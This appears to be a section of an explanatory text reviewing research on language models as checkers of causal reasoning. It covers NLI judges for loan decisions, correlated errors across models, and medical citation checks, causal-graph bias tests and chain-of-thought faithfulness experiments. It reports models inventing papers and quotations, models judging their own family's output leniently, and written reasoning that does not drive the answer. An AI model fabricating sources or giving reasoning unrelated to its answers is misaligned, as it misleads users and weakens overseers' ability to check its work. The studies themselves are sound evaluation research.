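In *Natural Language Inference as a Judge*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested NLI on reasoning about loans. They gave three small language models descriptions of 100 loan applicants from a public German dataset, half good cases and half bad. Each model classified the applicants and listed its reasons, which produced 1,872 reasoning points. Two of the researchers, who work at American Express, labelled every point and settled disagreements with senior colleagues. They found factual errors in 72 points (3.9%) and causal errors in another 329 (17.6%).

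A "causal error" here is a stated reason that supports the opposite verdict. In an invented example, a model classifies an applicant as a good risk and lists several missed payments as a reason. This is a non sequitur, but it isn't an unsupported causal claim, because it doesn't include a claim that one thing changes another.

To look for factual errors, the researchers used the applicant's description as the premise and the reasoning point as the hypothesis. For causal errors, they used the point as the premise and the verdict as the hypothesis. They compared two kinds of checker. Encoders are fairly small models that read a text and output probabilities for a few labels, while the general language models answered yes or no when asked whether the premise implies the hypothesis. The table gives F1 scores for some of the checkers, before and after fine-tuning on two thirds of the labelled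 points. The last row gives the score for flagging every point.

| Checker | Factual errors: before | after | Causal errors: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (encoder) | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | not tested | 0.31 | not tested |
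| Flag everything | 0.07 | | 0.30 | |

Before fine-tuning, no checker detected causal errors well, and GPT-4o did about as well as flagging everything. GPT-4o was the best at detecting factual errors, but the encoders beat most of the other language models. The question the models were asked may be part of the problem, because having a steady job doesn't strictly imply that someone is a good credit risk, so a careful model could answer "no" to many sensible reasons.

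Fine-tuning helped every checker, but the high scores for causal errors probably don't carry over to harder arguments. There are only two possible verdicts, so a checker can do well by learning which facts are good signs and which are bad, then flagging any mismatch with the verdict. The tablet argument has no such mismatch, because the 18-point gap fits the claim that tablets work.

Wu and colleagues also left out the neutral category, which is where the tablet claim belongs. They rescaled the probabilities of entailment and contradiction to add up to one and accepted a point if the rescaled probability of entailment was at least 50%. Suppose an encoder gives the tablet claim a 97% probability of being neutral, 2% of entailment and 1% of contradiction. After rescaling, the probability of entailment is 0.02 / 0.03, or 67%, so the checker accepts an unsupported claim whose original probability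 of entailment was only 2%.

The untuned language models were sometimes more lenient towards flawed points that they or a model from the same family had written. Fine-tuning appeared to reduce this bias, but the researchers report only changes in p-values, so the size of the bias is unclear. The fine-tuned models also miss so few errors that little bias could show up in their results.

### Fourteen models with the same blind spots

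Using a model from another company should avoid favouritism towards a model's own output, but different models can still make the same mistakes. One study of these common mistakes comes from SemEval, a yearly set of shared tests for language software. In Task 12 of the 2026 edition, a system reads news documents about an event and picks one or more causes from four options. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a winning system and analyses the errors of 14 models from seven families on 400 of the questions.

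On 42 questions, none of the 14 models gave exactly the right answer. The models chose 1.2 options on average where the answer key had 2.4. The researchers attribute 38 of the 42 failures to three biases:

| Bias | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete causal chains | 18 | For a question about martial law in South Korea, the key lists three links in the chain of events. All 14 models chose only one. |
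| Preference for the nearest cause | 11 | Asked why Taliban fighters spread across Kabul, 12 models chose the Afghan president's flight. The key has the start of the US withdrawal weeks earlier. |
| Preference for the salient cause | 9 | Asked why Lebanon's prime minister resigned, all 14 chose the explosion that killed 200 people in Beirut and left out the destruction of medical infrastructure. |

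These biases could make a checker miss gaps in causal explanations. A checker biased toward the nearest cause might accept "the president's flight caused the fall of Kabul" as a full explanation, and one that skips links in a causal chain won't detect when an author has skipped them too.

Karafyllis and colleagues report that errors overlapped across model families twice as much as they would if the models failed independently. They suggest that the models made the same errors because of habits learned in training rather than because of the prompt. But the prompt is a strong rival explanation. It told every model to avoid multi-step causal chains and to choose several options only if each was sufficient by itself to cause the event. A model that followed those instructions would leave out the US withdrawal, which made the Taliban's advance possible but wasn't sufficient by itself to bring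 fighters into Kabul that day. Difficulty is another shared cause, since a question with a debatable answer key will produce errors in all the models at once.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of shared errors because it examines which wrong answers models gave. On one leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would produce agreement even without shared training. Whatever the cause, this agreement makes one model less useful for checking another.

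Suppose a checker answers each question itself and objects when its answer differs from the author's. If it also gets half of the author's missed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the author on 60% of those, it will approve 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the author's errors. Two such checkers would both approve only 9% of the errors if their mistakes were independent, but up to 30% if they made the same mistakes. Because models can make the same mistakes, unanimous approval from several of them is weaker evidence than it appears.

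Even a different type of checker may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automated judge and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. A checker is more likely to catch what the author missed if it has access to different information. For example, it can look up a cited paper or recompute a result with a symbolic verifier.

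### Right verdicts, invented papers

*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models on 17 hypotheses of the form "diabetes causes renal disease". The hypotheses came from an earlier analysis of diabetic patients who kept returning to emergency rooms. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the 17 hypotheses to be supported. Each model was asked whether the scientific literature contained evidence for each hypothesis. If the answer was yes, the model had to provide three papers, each with a link, the abstract and an exact quotation.

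The models got between 9 and 14 of the 17 verdicts right (53% to 82%). Always answering yes would have scored 11, or 65%. Most of the models accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, but they rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones. The prompt may have encouraged them to accept hypotheses, because it described the model as "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis". Six unsupported hypotheses are too few to compare the models reliably.

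Two annotators then checked whether each cited paper existed, whether its link was correct, and whether the paper supported the hypothesis:

| Model | Correct verdicts (of 17) | Papers cited | Real papers | Correct links | Papers that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 48 | 28 | 21 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 48 | 26 | 11 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 46 | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 45 | 14 | 1 | 11 |
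| Gemini Flash | 12 | 48 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 42 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen | 12 | 46 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral | 12 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Altogether, 103 of the 369 cited papers (28%) were real, and 67 (18%) were real and supported the claim. Only nine quotations were genuine. (GPT-4o's results don't fit together. The paper says that it recognised 54% of the supported hypotheses, in which case it answered yes at most 12 times and should have cited at most 36 papers.)

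Llama 4 Maverick had the most correct verdicts, so a test that counted only verdicts would have ranked it first. Its claims were mostly true, but only one of its 42 citations supported the claim it was cited for. Gemini Pro had much better citations but still accepted five of the six unsupported hypotheses.

All eight models are now old, and several had no access to a search engine. Current models that search the web probably invent far fewer papers. That would fix the easier part of the problem, because a program can check whether a title exists and matches its link. Someone still has to read the paper to tell whether it supports a causal claim or reports only an association.

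### Causal graphs for biased answers

A model can also be asked to show its causal assumptions directly. Xie, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *BiasCause*, wrote 1,788 questions that touch on gender, race, age and five other sensitive attributes. They asked four models to answer each one and draw the causal graph behind the answer. Another model then sorted the graphs into types:

- A graph is mistaken if it contains an arrow that isn't a real causal relation.
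- It is biased if a path leads from a sensitive attribute to an outcome where the researchers think fairness requires that the attribute make no difference, such as intelligence or personality.
- It is contextually grounded if such a path leads to some other outcome, such as a disease or a historical event.

One set of questions invites a stereotype, such as who is more likely to care for elderly parents, and the expected answer is that this can't be determined. Another set gives only a person's name and asks for a job recommendation, and again the right response is not to guess. A third set asks about matters of record, such as who made up most of the workforce in early textile mills.

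| Model | Stereotype questions | Name questions | Questions of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 10.2% | 14.7% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6% | 0.2% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.8% | 1.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.1% | 0.0% | 94.0% |

The graphs show how the models justified these answers. For roughly half of the name questions, the graph ran from the name to a gender or race, and from there to a suitable job. The arrow from name to gender is reversed, since parents usually choose a name after they know the child's sex. A reader who saw only the recommendation "Edward: engineer" could not spot this error.

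However, a causal claim can be biased by the benchmark's definition and still be supported by evidence. Women do more of the care for elderly parents in many countries, plausibly because of social expectations, so an arrow from gender to caregiving could be correct. It counts as biased under the benchmark regardless of the evidence, because caregiving is on the researchers' list of protected outcomes.

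The request for a graph may also have produced some of the errors. "Who is more likely to care for elderly parents?" is about association, but a model that has to add a causal graph must turn its answer into a causal claim. When Xie and colleagues removed the request, Claude's accuracy on the stereotype questions rose from 3.1% to 30.0% and Gemini's from 13.8% to 27.1%. The other two models' accuracy hardly changed.

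A graph drawn after the answer may be only a justification for it. To test this, the researchers told Gemma to draw the graph before answering on 72 of the questions. The answer stayed the same in 65 cases, which they take as evidence that the models were not mainly inventing graphs to fit their answers. But the answers would also stay the same if the graphs had no influence on them, so the result fits both explanations.

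### Did the reasoning produce the answer?

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Checking whether the evidence supports the causal claims in that chain is different from checking its faithfulness, the term researchers use for whether the chain produced the answer.

Suppose a model concludes that tablets work, citing a lottery among 400 schools that showed a five-point gain. If the lottery is real, it supports the conclusion, even if the model would have given the same answer without it, for example because the user seemed keen on tablets. A ministry deciding whether to buy tablets needs to know only whether the argument is good. Someone who wants to rely on the model's next hundred conclusions also needs to know whether the model will base them on the evidence. A model's written reasoning can also be faithful, meaning that it led the model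 to its answer, but leave the conclusion unsupported because it infers cause from correlation alone.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, March 2026) tests separately whether a model's answer matches its written reasoning and whether the answer changes when that reasoning is edited. It uses four tasks in which the model first writes down an intermediate result, and a fixed rule then determines the answer. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist, and the grade is the sum of the points. The researchers checked whether the model's grade matched its own checklist. Then they edited only the checklist and asked for the grade again, which is an intervention, $do(M = M^*)$, on the written reasoning $M$. Some edits corrected a mistake, and others changed a correct checklist.

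The table shows how often two of the twelve models gave an answer that matched their own intermediate result, and how often they did so both before and after the edit:

| Task | Intermediate result | Llama 3.1 70B: before | before and after | Qwen3 235B: before | before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer | checklist | 70% | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| Check a factual claim | answers to yes-or-no questions | 81% | 59% | 45% | 10% |
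| Check a statement against a table | database query | 47% | 35% | 66% | 56% |
| Predict a program's output | value of each variable, step by step | 60% | 43% | 74% | 16% |

The last task shows most clearly why good reasoning need not be faithful. Qwen3's answer usually agreed with the steps it had written, but when Somov and colleagues changed one value in correct steps, the answer often didn't change with it. They suggest that strong models can work out the output directly from the program. In those cases, a reader could check every step of the original trace, find no errors, and still not know that the answer didn't depend on it.

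Ignoring the edit can be sensible. If the program plainly sets a variable to 4 and the edited trace has it at 5, the model should return the program's true output. The experiment also can't rule out that the trace produced the original answer. A model may use its trace when the trace looks right and recompute the answer when it doesn't, just as the trainee assassin's shot killed the victim even though a supervisor stood ready to fire. Editing the trace tests whether the answer depends on it, which is what matters to someone who hopes to correct the model by correcting its reasoning.

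The same test works on a model judge. Suppose a judge fills in Walton's critical questions for the tablet argument, notes that nobody knows how the schools got tablets, and returns "unsupported". A user could change that note to say that the schools drew lots, and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the list of questions doesn't decide the verdict. In the experiment, stronger instructions to follow the edited text helped only a little. The gap mostly disappeared when the model passed its intermediate result to an external program, which then applied the fixed rule to get the answer.
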